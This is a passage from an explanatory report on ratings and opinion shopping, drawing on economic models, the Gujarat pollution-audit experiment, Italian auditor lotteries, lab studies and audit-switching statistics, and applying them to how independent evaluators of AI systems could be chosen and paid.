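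In Lerner and Tirole's model, regulation cannot improve on private choices when a standard is mildly attractive, and partial regulation makes matters worse when the standard is very attractive. These results depend on users knowing how friendly each certifier is and being free to reject the product, and on the owner being unable to try one certifier after another in secret. The model includes only owners, certifiers and users, so its conclusions do not cover harm to bystanders, who neither read the certificate nor decide whether to adopt the product.

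### Honest ratings and selective publication

Sellers can mislead buyers even when every overseer is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) showed this for credit ratings. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) describes the model as one in which each agency gives an unbiased forecast, but sellers collect several and disclose only those they like. Buyers are naive and do not account for the undisclosed forecasts.

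The effect of shopping for ratings depends on how much honest raters disagree. If three raters make independent, normally distributed errors, the most favourable forecast will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations too favourable. The standard deviation is tiny for a simple asset, so there is little to gain from shopping, but it may be large for a complex one. Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain what went wrong with ratings of complex securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

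The certificates in the running example behave much the same way. If overseers wrongly refused only 1% of safe systems and wrongly passed only 2% of unsafe ones, three secret tries would raise the chance that a certified system is unsafe from 0.2% to about 0.65%. In the original example, the chance rises from 2.4% to 5.1%. Better tests therefore reduce the damage from shopping, even if the rules stay the same. The result holds only if the raters make different mistakes, the seller can hide bad ratings, and buyers fail to notice.

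### Raters who can lie

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) also let the raters lie. Half of all investments are good and never default, and the other half are bad and default with probability p. A rater receives a private signal that is right with probability q > 1/2 and then proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. Sophisticated investors allow for these incentives, while trusting investors take a published rating at face value and treat an unrated investment as average.

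If an investment defaults, investors discover whether the rater knowingly overrated it. If it did, they ignore its ratings from then on, and it loses future profits worth R. An investment with a bad signal is truly bad with probability q, and a bad investment defaults with probability p, so lying about an investment with a bad signal costs the rater qpR on average. The rater inflates its ratings whenever the fee is higher than that. Inflation is more likely when there are many trusting investors, because issuers will pay more for a good rating. It is also more likely in a boom, when defaults are rare, and for large or repeat customers.

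The most surprising result is that two honest raters produce a worse outcome than one. Suppose each rater's signal is right 80% of the time. A single honest rater gives a bad investment a good rating 20% of the time. With two, by the disjunctive formula, the issuer gets at least one good rating 36% of the time, and can publish that one alone. Trusting investors then buy too much. The issuer may also set a price so high that sophisticated investors, who would have bought at a fair price, stay away. The second rater produces useful information, but the issuer suppresses it when it is unfavourable.

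This requires enough trusting investors to make shopping worthwhile, which Bolton and colleagues assume. There is an exception when competition makes raters honest, because two honest raters do better than one that inflates. A second good rating adds less value than the first, so competing raters earn lower fees and have less to gain from a lie. But a competing rater probably also has less future profit to lose. In the model, competition can make a dishonest market honest only when few investors are trusting, and this is most likely when the second rating adds little information. When Bolton and colleagues calculate the value of a reputation from later profits instead of fixing it in advance, a single rater and two competitors inflate under exactly the same conditions, so the exception disappears.

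Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, also model raters that weigh fees against reputation, but they find that competing raters are more prone to inflate than a monopolist is. Both papers conclude that competition can lower welfare. In Bolton and colleagues' main result, this happens because issuers select among honest ratings, whereas in Camanho and colleagues' model the raters lower their own standards. Publishing every rating would solve the first problem but do much less about the second, because the ratings would already be inflated.

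One remedy Bolton and colleagues consider is to require issuers to buy ratings from both agencies. This works better than letting issuers choose, because neither agency can lose the sale by giving a bad rating and investors see both ratings. Neither rating has to be good, so this differs from conjunctive approval. An AI law could similarly require developers to publish reports from two evaluators, without giving either evaluator a veto.

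Another remedy is to make the issuer pay before it learns the rating. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement of this kind with the three largest agencies. In the model, payment in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but the issuer can still hide a bad one, so the law must also require publication. An agency that receives the same fee whatever it does may also stop putting effort into the analysis, so Bolton and colleagues want a regulator to oversee its methods. Informal conversations are hard to police too, and an issuer that can sound out an agency before hiring it may never commission a rating that the law could force anyone to publish.

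### What happens when refusals become public

Publishing refusals would expose secret retries and, in the running example, let users separate the 2.4% group from the 61% group. It would also change how developers behave. Farhi and colleagues model how sellers change their first choice of certifier when they can no longer hide a failure.

In the basic model, a product is of high, low or abysmal quality, and the seller does not know which. A strict certifier approves only high quality, while a lenient one also approves low quality. Both are truthful, and buyers know what each certificate means and won't consider a product without one. A seller can approach only one certifier at a time, and waiting for a second review is costly.

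Suppose buyers pay 10 for a high-quality product and 4 for a low-quality one, half of the acceptable products are high-quality, and a delay costs the seller 10% of the price. If every seller went straight to the lenient certifier, buyers would pay the average value, 7. But one seller could then do better by trying the strict certifier first. It would get 10 half the time, and otherwise it would hide the refusal and sell for 7 after a delay, which is worth 6.3. That averages 8.15, so every seller tries the strict certifier first.

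Buyers infer that a product with the lenient certificate must have failed the strict review, so they pay only 4 for it, which is worth 3.6 to the seller after the delay. Sellers now average 6.8, less than the 7 they would have averaged if nobody had tried the strict certifier first. No seller can avoid this by going straight to the lenient certifier, because buyers would assume the strict one had refused the product and would still pay only 4.

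If refusals become public, buyers can tell a seller who failed the strict review from one who never tried it. Applying to the strict certifier first is then worth 6.8 even for the first seller to do it, so everyone goes directly to the lenient certifier and gets 7. Sellers are better off, but buyers can no longer tell high quality from low. Farhi and colleagues find in general that compulsory disclosure never hurts sellers as a group, while its effect on buyers depends on how sellers set prices. When sellers can invest in quality, disclosure may also lead them to invest less, because fewer of them seek the strict certificate that made the investment worthwhile.

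A law that requires refusals to be published could therefore end secret retries but also send more developers to the most lenient evaluator, which is a reason to limit developers' choice of evaluator as well. This objection to disclosure is weaker where the law treats all licensed certificates as equal, because developers would then have little reason to try the strictest evaluator first even if refusals stayed secret. Farhi and colleagues also say that the case for disclosure is stronger when buyers are naive.

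Certifiers will not publish their refusals voluntarily. A strict certifier that publishes them loses applicants to one that does not, and even if strict certifiers agreed to publish together, they would lose because they would become less attractive as a group. Farhi and colleagues mention the SAT, an American university entrance test. Its owner used to report all of a student's scores, but in 2009 it began letting students choose which to send. Critics asked whether the owner was responding to competition from the ACT, a rival test that had long allowed this.

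Farhi and colleagues attribute certifiers' secrecy about refusals to sellers' power to choose the certifier, and find that it would persist even if buyers paid. On this account, charging the public for AI evaluations would not make evaluators disclose refusals as long as developers still chose the evaluator.

### When competition raises standards

The best argument for letting developers choose their evaluator is that evaluators would then compete to be trusted. A certificate is useful to a developer because it persuades someone. If customers know that an evaluator passes almost anything, its certificate persuades nobody, and a developer with a good product will pay more for a certificate from a strict evaluator. A monopoly evaluator might have less reason to be strict, since customers could not compare it with others.

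Several models support this. According to Farhi and colleagues' summary, Lizzeri (1999) found that a monopoly certifier may reveal nothing about quality, or only that a product meets a minimum standard, while competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. In that model, sellers know the quality of their products and the public can see who has applied. In Morrison and White's (2005) model of banking, regulators differ in perceived ability, and a bank approved by a tough regulator can attract more deposits. A refused bank can get a second chance, but applications are again public.

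In an earlier model from 2007, Bolton and colleagues found that competition made banks less likely to oversell their own products to customers they advised, because each bank wanted to distinguish its products from its rivals'. They explain the different result for credit ratings partly by noting that an issuer can buy two ratings and use both, so a second agency does not simply replace the first. An AI developer that must hire exactly one evaluator is closer to a customer choosing between banks, but the developer is choosing a judge of its own product rather than a product to buy.

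Inflated certificates can hurt the certifier too. *The Credibility of Certifiers* models sellers who pay a certifier that can give them inflated certificates at some cost to itself. Buyers are not fooled in equilibrium, and the certifier would earn more if it stopped inflating and buyers believed that it had. But once buyers trust it, it is tempted to sell one more inflated certificate. It should therefore welcome outside inspection or anything else that makes its promise not to inflate believable.

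Secret retries can hurt developers in a similar way. Users who require more than 30 safe systems for each unsafe one will adopt a system after a single review, because an average applicant's certificate then corresponds to about 41. If they suspect up to three secret tries, the ratio falls to 18 and they don't adopt it. A developer that passed the first time cannot prove that it has no hidden refusals elsewhere. Developers as a group would gain from a public register of refusals, so even on the optimistic view, the market may need a rule to work.

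The argument is fairly convincing for products whose buyers are experts and bear the losses themselves. A hospital choosing diagnostic software might compare evaluators' records and insist on a strict one. The argument is less convincing if a certificate is valuable mainly because the law requires it. Any licensed evaluator's certificate then meets the requirement, so the developer gains nothing from a stricter one. Bolton and colleagues note a similar effect in finance, where rules that let managers buy only highly rated investments can encourage them to accept ratings without much thought. A liability shield that treats all certificates equally would have the same weakness.

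Customers also have little reason to demand strictness when the harm would fall on others. A company that uses a model to write software may care whether the code works, and much less whether the model could help a stranger attack a power grid. In the table of developers' records, users refuse a system when the danger to them outweighs the benefit. If most of the danger falls on outsiders, users will accept lenient certificates that the outsiders would reject.

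Reputation works best when failures are frequent, visible and easy to trace to the evaluator. Even then, a monopoly rater may build a reputation for accuracy and later exploit it by selling inflated ratings, as Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet find in a model that Bolton and colleagues discuss. Reputation is a weaker check when disasters are rare. Suppose an evaluator can earn $1 million by approving a model it knows to be dangerous, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an accident will reveal the danger. By Bolton and colleagues' condition, the evaluator will refuse only if its reputation is worth more than $1 billion.

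## Experiments that changed who picks and pays the auditor

Models of competing certifiers disagree largely because they assume different things about how an overseer behaves when the applicant can choose it. Researchers have tested this behavior by changing who picks or pays the auditor and then checking the auditor's reports against the truth. The most thorough such field experiment took place in Gujarat, India, where private auditors measure factory pollution.

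### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Under the usual system, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, take air and water samples, and report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant could choose any certified firm, so it could look for a lenient one. The rules already included safeguards like those proposed for AI evaluators. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

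In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these safeguards achieved little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. So many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

To check what the plants emitted, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements. The contrast was starkest for particles in boiler smoke, where the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported 73% of plants at 75% to 100% of the limit and only 7% above it. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. This difference was evidence of fraud. If plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator had set the limit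 where most plants could meet it, the engineers' readings would have clustered just below the limit too. The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, perhaps because inventing a plausible number was cheaper than measuring a low one. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that had to submit these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009, the researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that firm. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineers then repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds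 but not which readings the engineers would check. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy while keeping the average at 45,000 rupees. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. The share of particle readings just below the limit fell from 73% to 39%, but the engineers found only 14% at the same group of plants, so some auditors evidently kept inventing numbers. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

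Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations, since an honest report changed behaviour only where a serious penalty was likely to follow. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under one and a half times.

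The size of the fall depends partly on a few heavily polluting plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to 0.14 or 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They also estimate, very tentatively, that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. The system did nothing about plants that avoided the audit altogether, and around 30% of plants in both groups filed no report in a typical year.

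### Which parts of the package mattered

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much random assignment, central payment or repeat measurement contributed, because every plant under the new system got all three. There were too few plants to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, central payment would not stop them from shopping for lenient ones, and auditors known for leniency would still win business even if engineers repeated the readings. With random assignment but the old low fee, auditors could not have afforded the sampling.

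The bonuses for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell gradually during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the bonuses began. The most likely explanation is more honest reporting, since actual pollution was probably falling. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so anything else that changed for those plants at the start of the year could also explain the rise.

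There is less evidence on repeat measurements. Audit firms became more accurate at plants under the old system after engineers had rechecked one of their clients, which suggests that fear of a check improves accuracy even without a bonus. Firms working under both systems had the extra income from the higher fee whichever plant they were visiting, yet they were more honest only at plants under the new system. So a shortage of money alone doesn't explain their false reports. The higher fee may still have helped by giving them more to lose.

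Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, Duflo and colleagues' research network, software now assigns the auditors, which leaves auditors and officials no discretion, and plants pay a fixed amount. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new rules require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

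### Random assignment in Italian municipalities

A reform in Italy comes closer to testing random assignment by itself. Mayors used to choose the accountants who audited their municipal budgets. From December 2012, as each incumbent's three-year term ended, local offices of the Interior Ministry drew the next auditor by lot. The national rules on auditors' pay and duties stayed the same. Terms ended at different times for historical reasons, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare municipalities that already had a randomly drawn auditor with those that did not yet have one.

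Assigning auditors at random raised net budget surpluses by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mainly because municipalities collected more property tax. It also broke up some close relationships between auditors and municipalities. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited and 57% won a second term. Afterwards, both figures were about 1% or lower.

Besides changing who chose the auditor, the lottery ended reappointment and attracted almost 14,000 new auditors, who accounted for much of the improvement in small municipalities. Larger municipalities could draw only auditors with municipal experience, and their finances improved too, so the new auditors can't fully explain the improvement. The effects were also stronger where the last auditor chosen by the mayor was in a first term and could still hope for a second, which fits the idea that auditors had been trying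 to please whoever might rehire them.

Vannutelli also found larger effects where the auditors had more expertise, so a lottery that ignores skill may undo some of the benefit of independence. The national government wanted bigger surpluses, but they are only indirect evidence that the audits became more accurate, because nobody in Italy remeasured the underlying facts as the engineers had in Gujarat. The reform was partly reversed in December 2019, when large municipalities regained the power to appoint the head of their auditors' committee.

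### Laboratory markets for auditors

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the truth and can change one rule at a time. In the standard set-up, some participants play managers who sell assets, others play investors who risk overpaying for them, and others play auditors who check the managers' reports of what the assets are worth. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, varied who could hire and fire the auditor and counted violations of independence. Auditors committed fewer violations when investors held that power than when managers did. This fits the optimistic models in which certifiers compete to be trusted, since the investors who choose the auditor are also the ones who can lose money from a false report.

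Pensamiento and Valdés separate choosing an auditor from paying one in *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, an experiment modelled on checks of suppliers' labour and social practices. Each auditor saw imperfect evidence about whether a firm was good or bad, then reported it as one or the other. The fee was always 60 tokens. In one version, firms saw the auditors' past reports, chose between two auditors and paid the fee. In another, the firm paid an auditor assigned at random. In the third, the auditor was also assigned at random, but the firm did not pay. The evidence was equally favourable on average in all three versions, with a 54% chance that the firm was good.

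| Arrangement | Favourable reports, first study | Favourable reports, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Firm chooses and pays | 74% | 69% |
| Firm pays, random assignment | 60% | 64% |
| Firm neither chooses nor pays | 64% | 62% |

Auditors were no more lenient when firms paid them but did not choose them. The effect of choice was weaker in the second study, where the overall differences could be due to chance, but it was clear in the cases that mattered most, when the evidence suggested the firm was probably bad. In those cases, auditors gave a favourable report 42% of the time if firms chose them, compared with about 20% under either form of random assignment.

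Many auditors reported a firm as good while believing that it was probably bad, so being chosen had not given them a better opinion of the firm. This leniency was concentrated among auditors whom a firm had actively picked, rather than those left for the second firm, and among those who said they felt obliged to the firm. Firms also rewarded leniency. Auditors who had given favourable reports more than 80% of the time were picked by the first firm in 65% of later rounds, compared with 34% to 42% for stricter auditors.

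Pensamiento and Valdés conclude that stopping a firm from choosing its auditor might be enough, even if the firm still pays. This goes a little beyond what their experiment tested, since it had no version where the firm chose the auditor and somebody else paid. The fee was also fixed, so firms couldn't offer more for a favorable report, which is the obvious way for payment to corrupt an auditor. The participants were mostly about 20 years old and met new partners each round, so nobody depended on a large client for years, as a real evaluator might.

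Working auditors show a similar bias. In the experiment reported in *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, a checklist made experienced auditors from a Big Four firm more lenient towards aggressive reporting. The effect was larger when the company's management had hired them than when an independent audit committee had. Other suspected conflicts of interest are harder to demonstrate. In *The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality* (Kowaleski, Mayhew and Tegeler, 2018), auditors also sold consulting services, and the planned analysis found no difference in audit quality. An unplanned analysis suggested that consulting made auditors cooperate more with managers, which raised quality when managers wanted a good audit and lowered it when they didn't.

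### Laboratory tests of voting rules

Few laboratory studies directly compare approval by all members, by a majority and by any one member. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) say in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* that earlier researchers studied only simple majority and unanimity. The most relevant experiments use mock juries, where conviction corresponds to approval.

The calculations for panels of overseers assumed that members judge the same way under every rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer argued that jurors should judge differently under different rules. If conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only when everyone else has voted to convict. Each juror then has the same reason to discount a private doubt as an overseer who holds one of several vetoes. The theory predicts that requiring unanimity can lead to more convictions of innocent people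 than majority rule.

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) compared unanimous and majority verdicts in juries of three and six. Under unanimity, many jurors voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, but unanimous juries still convicted fewer innocent defendants than majority juries did. If overseers behave the same way, each will become more lenient when all must approve, which will weaken the protection against false approvals but not eliminate it.

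Any one juror can acquit under unanimity, so the jury results are also indirect evidence about disjunctive approval if people vote the same way whether a single vote can approve or veto. They may not, because Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe found signs in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* that the framing of a voting rule can change its results. They also found that a majority rule with a separate veto used the members' information better than unanimity did. Under such a rule, a member can vote against a proposal without blocking it, so mild doubts and serious objections no longer have the same effect.

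Unanimity does better in some settings. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* argues that when members personally gain or lose from how they vote, majority rule lets each leave the unpopular vote to somebody else. Unanimity spreads the responsibility equally. An evaluator that fears losing a client by voting no might also be tempted to leave that vote to others. But the applicant could not choose the panel in any of these voting experiments.

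### Applying the results to AI evaluation

The finding most likely to carry over is that auditors are more lenient towards those who choose them. It held among students with only a small payment at stake, and it fits the results from Gujarat and Italy. Reports on AI auditing, such as *Outsider Oversight* (2022), already recommend that a regulator choose the auditor or a central fund pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours payment models in which the auditor does not depend directly on the audited company. If the laboratory result is right, changing who pays would leave the larger problem in place as long as developers still choose the auditor.

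The small number of AI developers makes other parts of the Gujarat system harder to copy. The researchers had hundreds of plants and more than 13,000 reported readings, enough to detect suspicious clustering and rank auditors by accuracy. A regulator with a dozen new frontier models a year could do neither reliably. It could still assign evaluators at random, but each evaluator would soon be assigned to the same developer again, and the developer could reward leniency with other work or better access.

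Changing evaluators often also has drawbacks. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. In a laboratory study described by the Isenberg School of Management, forcing companies to change auditors made the auditors less sceptical. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) warns that public appointment could cause delays, and that private auditors may get less access to evidence than a public body would.

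AI evaluation has no agreed measurement, which is a deeper problem. The engineers in Gujarat sampled the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods as the auditors. A second AI evaluator could rerun a test and discover that the first had invented its results, but it would miss whatever the test misses. Paying evaluators to agree with each other could make this worse, because an evaluator that noticed something unusual would lose money by reporting it.

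Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative from the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could have someone plant a hidden fault in a copy of a model and pay evaluators for finding it. The right answer would then be known, even if people disagreed about how dangerous the original model is. The test would cover only the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant, and it would work only if evaluators could not tell the altered copies from ordinary ones.

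## Statistical studies of auditors, credit raters and vehicle inspectors

Outside experiments, companies choose their own auditors for many reasons, and the records contain only the chosen auditor's opinion. To know whether a company gained from its choice, researchers would need the opinion another auditor would have given on the same accounts. They never see that opinion, and their main disputes are about how to estimate it.

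### Comparing opinions before and after a switch

An auditor who is satisfied with a company's accounts gives a clean opinion, and one who isn't may object to part of the accounts (a qualified opinion) or add a warning. The most common warning is a going-concern opinion, which expresses substantial doubt about whether the company can stay in business. Unfavorable opinions can lower the share price and make it harder to raise money, so managers have a reason to dismiss an auditor who is about to give one.

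Chow and Rice (1982) took a random sample of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion. But the companies that switched did not systematically move to audit firms that gave fewer qualified opinions, and limited evidence suggested that they were no more likely to get a clean opinion afterwards. Several later American studies also found no gain from switching, and some researchers concluded that opinion shopping was futile.

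The conclusion doesn't follow, because a struggling company can gain from switching auditors and still get a bad opinion. Suppose its old auditor would have given it another bad opinion with probability 80%, and the new one does so with probability 60%. Most companies in this position will still get a bad opinion after switching, even though switching made one less likely. The comparison also leaves out every company that kept its auditor, some of which may have stayed because their auditor was lenient.

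### Estimating what the other auditor would have said

In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (2000), Lennox estimated the audit opinion each British company would have received had it made the opposite decision about switching auditors. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) applied the same method to companies in the United States.

The first step is a model that predicts whether a company will get a bad opinion. It uses last year's opinion and facts about the company, such as its profits, debts, size and growth. It also lets new auditors react differently from established ones. In simplified form, the company's risk score is

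a + b × (last opinion) + c × (finances) + D × [d + e × (last opinion) + f × (finances)],

where D is 1 if the company dismissed its auditor and 0 if it kept the auditor. The part in square brackets is the difference a new auditor makes. A standard formula (a probit model) turns the score into a probability.

Next, Lennox calculates the score twice for every company, once with D set to 0 and once with D set to 1, regardless of whether the company actually changed auditors. This gives P₀, the probability of a bad opinion if the company keeps its auditor, and P₁, the probability if it hires a new one.

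Finally, a second model predicts dismissals from P₀ − P₁ and other reasons for changing auditors, such as financial distress or rapid growth. If companies dismiss their auditors more often when P₀ − P₁ is large, Lennox concludes that they are shopping for opinions.

Lennox found that British companies would have received bad opinions more often if they had made the opposite decisions about whether to keep or replace their auditors. Leaving out the companies that kept their auditors would have hidden this result. This suggested that the American studies had missed opinion shopping because of their method.

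The American data covered 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor and 828 dismissals from 1996 to 1998. New auditors were less likely than established ones to give a bad opinion to a company that had received one the year before, but more likely to give one to a company whose last opinion was clean. Dismissals followed the same pattern, and Lennox estimates that opinion shopping motivated 142 of them, or 17%. Switching lowered the predicted chance of a bad opinion by an average of 18 percentage points in these cases and raised it by almost 2 points in the other dismissals. Across all 828, the average drop was less than 2 points, so a simple comparison could miss the effect.

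Other details fit this interpretation. The median shopping dismissal came 28 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 85 days for other dismissals. That close to year-end, managers probably have a good idea of what the auditor will say, and a replacement has less time to find problems. Audit committees, the directors responsible for overseeing the audit, approved 38% of the shopping dismissals and 65% of the others. Independent members were more likely to leave a committee that had disapproved of a shopping dismissal, although the records don't show whether they resigned in protest or lost their seats.

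### How far to trust the estimates

The 17% figure is less certain than it looks. Lennox counts a dismissal as opinion shopping whenever P₀ is greater than P₁, so a company that changed auditors to save money would count if the new auditor was also more lenient. Few companies gave a reason for the dismissal, but the most common reason was lower fees. Removing those companies that gave reasons hardly changed the overall result. Dismissals are rare, so 142 of them amount to less than 1% of the decisions in the sample.

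A more serious problem is that the model's estimates of how new auditors behave are based on companies that chose to switch. If those companies sounded out their new auditors first, a company that switched without doing so might not get the same leniency. The model also leaves out what the auditor found in the company's books, which managers usually know. So it may attribute some decisions to the wrong motive and miss some opinion shopping.

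Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found that British managers kept or replaced auditors to avoid qualified reports, but also that new auditors were less accurate because they knew less about the company. Lennox concluded that this opinion shopping did not necessarily harm investors. For example, a healthy company that keeps its auditor to avoid a mistaken warning gets a more accurate report as well as a more favourable one.

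The accounting researchers DeFond and Zhang (2014) criticised this line of research as not very productive. According to Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, DeFond and Zhang objected that the results did not seem to carry over to the United States and that every study measured audit quality only by audit opinions.

### Competition between auditors

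Newton and colleagues therefore studied auditors' opinions on internal controls instead. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors of many American companies must also judge whether the company's internal controls would prevent or catch serious errors in its accounts. If the auditor calls a flaw a "material weakness" and the company hasn't fixed it by the end of the year, the opinion must be adverse. For a "significant deficiency", the auditor only has to tell the managers and the audit committee. Auditors can honestly disagree about which label fits, so a company can benefit from finding one who prefers the milder label.

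Newton and colleagues applied Lennox's method to 11,361 company-years from 2005 to 2011 and found that companies shopped for clean opinions on their controls. All the companies had previously used a Big Four audit firm, and 322 of them changed auditors. The evidence was weaker among companies that stayed with the Big Four, so some of the leniency probably came from smaller audit firms.

Opinion shopping was most common where auditors faced strong local competition. One of Newton and colleagues' measures of competition was how close the auditor's nearest rival in the same city came to its share of audit fees. Using one version of their shopping measure, they found clear evidence of shopping in the more competitive half of markets and none in the other half. Using the other version, they found some evidence in both halves, but it was more consistent in the more competitive half. As in Lennox's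 data, dismissals late in the year were more closely linked to shopping than early ones.

In 1,124 company-years, the audit is known to have missed something, because the company reported no material weakness but later had to correct its accounts. The study found some evidence of shopping in this group too, which may help explain why investors didn't hear about the weaknesses sooner.

Other studies of competition reach the opposite conclusion. *The existence and effect of competition in the audit market* lists several that link markets with fewer competing auditors to higher fees and worse audits or financial reports, and suggests that the evidence conflicts partly because competition is hard to measure directly. Not every company that dismisses its auditor after a bad opinion is trying to escape scrutiny. Newton and colleagues describe a study by Ettredge and others (2011), which found that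 companies with adverse opinions on their controls were more likely to dismiss their auditors, but also more likely to choose higher-quality replacements.

Newton and colleagues found shopping for going-concern opinions in data from before Sarbanes-Oxley, but not after. This conflicts with two other studies. Chen, Francis and Hou (2017), in *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches*, found that between 2000 and 2017, American companies avoided going-concern opinions by switching to a different office of the same audit firm. According to a research summary from the American Accounting Association, 57% of companies in one sample shopped for opinions. Of these, 16% received going-concern opinions, compared with 28% of the rest.

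The samples may explain part of the disagreement. Fewer than 1% of Newton and colleagues' company-years had a going-concern opinion, which leaves few cases in which to find shopping. In their version of the method, a company counts as shopping if it kept or changed its auditor, whichever had the lower predicted risk of a bad opinion. With only two options, many companies would do that by chance. If the 57% uses the same definition, it doesn't mean that more than half of the companies went looking for a lenient auditor.

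A company can also ask for a different partner, the accountant who leads the audit, without leaving the audit firm. Chen and different co-authors (2016) found successful opinion shopping of this kind in China. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found none in a long series of Spanish data, although companies there did succeed by changing audit firms. For AI evaluation, these results are a reason to check who picks the team as well as who picks the organisation. Assigning developers to evaluators at random would achieve less if a developer could then ask for a more agreeable team.

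### Making companies disclose a change of auditor

American companies must tell the SEC promptly when they change auditors. At the time of Lennox's study, they also had to report any disagreements with the auditor and any bad opinions in the two preceding years, and whether the audit committee had recommended or approved the change. The outgoing auditor had to notify the SEC separately, which made it hard for a company to stay silent. Britain did not require companies to notify the London Stock Exchange of a change.

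Investors react to these reports. Lennox cites a 1982 study by Smith and Nichols, which found that share prices fell when a company announced a change of auditor and disclosed a disagreement. *The determinants of the market reaction to an announcement of a change in auditor*, a thesis on changes between 1980 and 1986, also links the market's reaction to earlier qualified opinions and disclosed disagreements. Managers who own shares therefore lose money when they dismiss an auditor and a disagreement is disclosed, which should deter some of them.

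It evidently doesn't deter all of them, since Lennox found opinion shopping in the United States despite these rules. The rules may still reduce shopping, but nobody knows how much there would have been without them. Comparing the United States with Britain doesn't show whether they do, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

The rules also have a gap. A company that dismisses its auditor a month before the end of the year has no bad opinion to report for that year, because the auditor never gave one. The company must report any disagreement with the auditor, but it may have changed auditors before an open disagreement arose. A public register of AI evaluators' refusals would have the same gap unless it also listed evaluations that a developer started and then cancelled.

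### Credit ratings and the arrival of a third agency

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit rating for decades, and lawmakers and regulators often called for more competition. Competition increased when a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious rival. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that ratings from Moody's and S&P then became higher and less informative. The ratings correlated less closely with the interest rates that investors demanded, and they predicted default less accurately.

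The falling accuracy matters because higher ratings alone could have meant that companies had become safer. But the study relies on Fitch's growth coinciding with these changes, and something else may have caused both. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels after accounting for hidden differences between industries.

If competition does inflate ratings, the formal models give two possible reasons. Issuers (the companies or banks that sell the debt) may publish only the best of several honest ratings, which is called ratings shopping, or agencies may lower their standards to win business, which is called catering.

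Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) looked for shopping among asset-backed securities, which are bonds that pay out of the income from loans such as mortgages. An issuer that shops tends to publish one good rating and suppress the others, so securities with a single rating should do worse. Agencies did later downgrade those securities more often. But most of the securities in the study had two or three ratings, and Benmelech and Dlugosz doubted that shopping had caused the collapse of ratings in the financial crisis. Their data also ended in January 2008, before many of the downgrades.

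### Why two top ratings were no safer than one

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested the two explanations on collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO pools many bonds or loans and divides the income into slices. Investors in the safest slice are paid first. The bank that designs the CDO wants that slice to be as large as possible while still earning the top rating, AAA.

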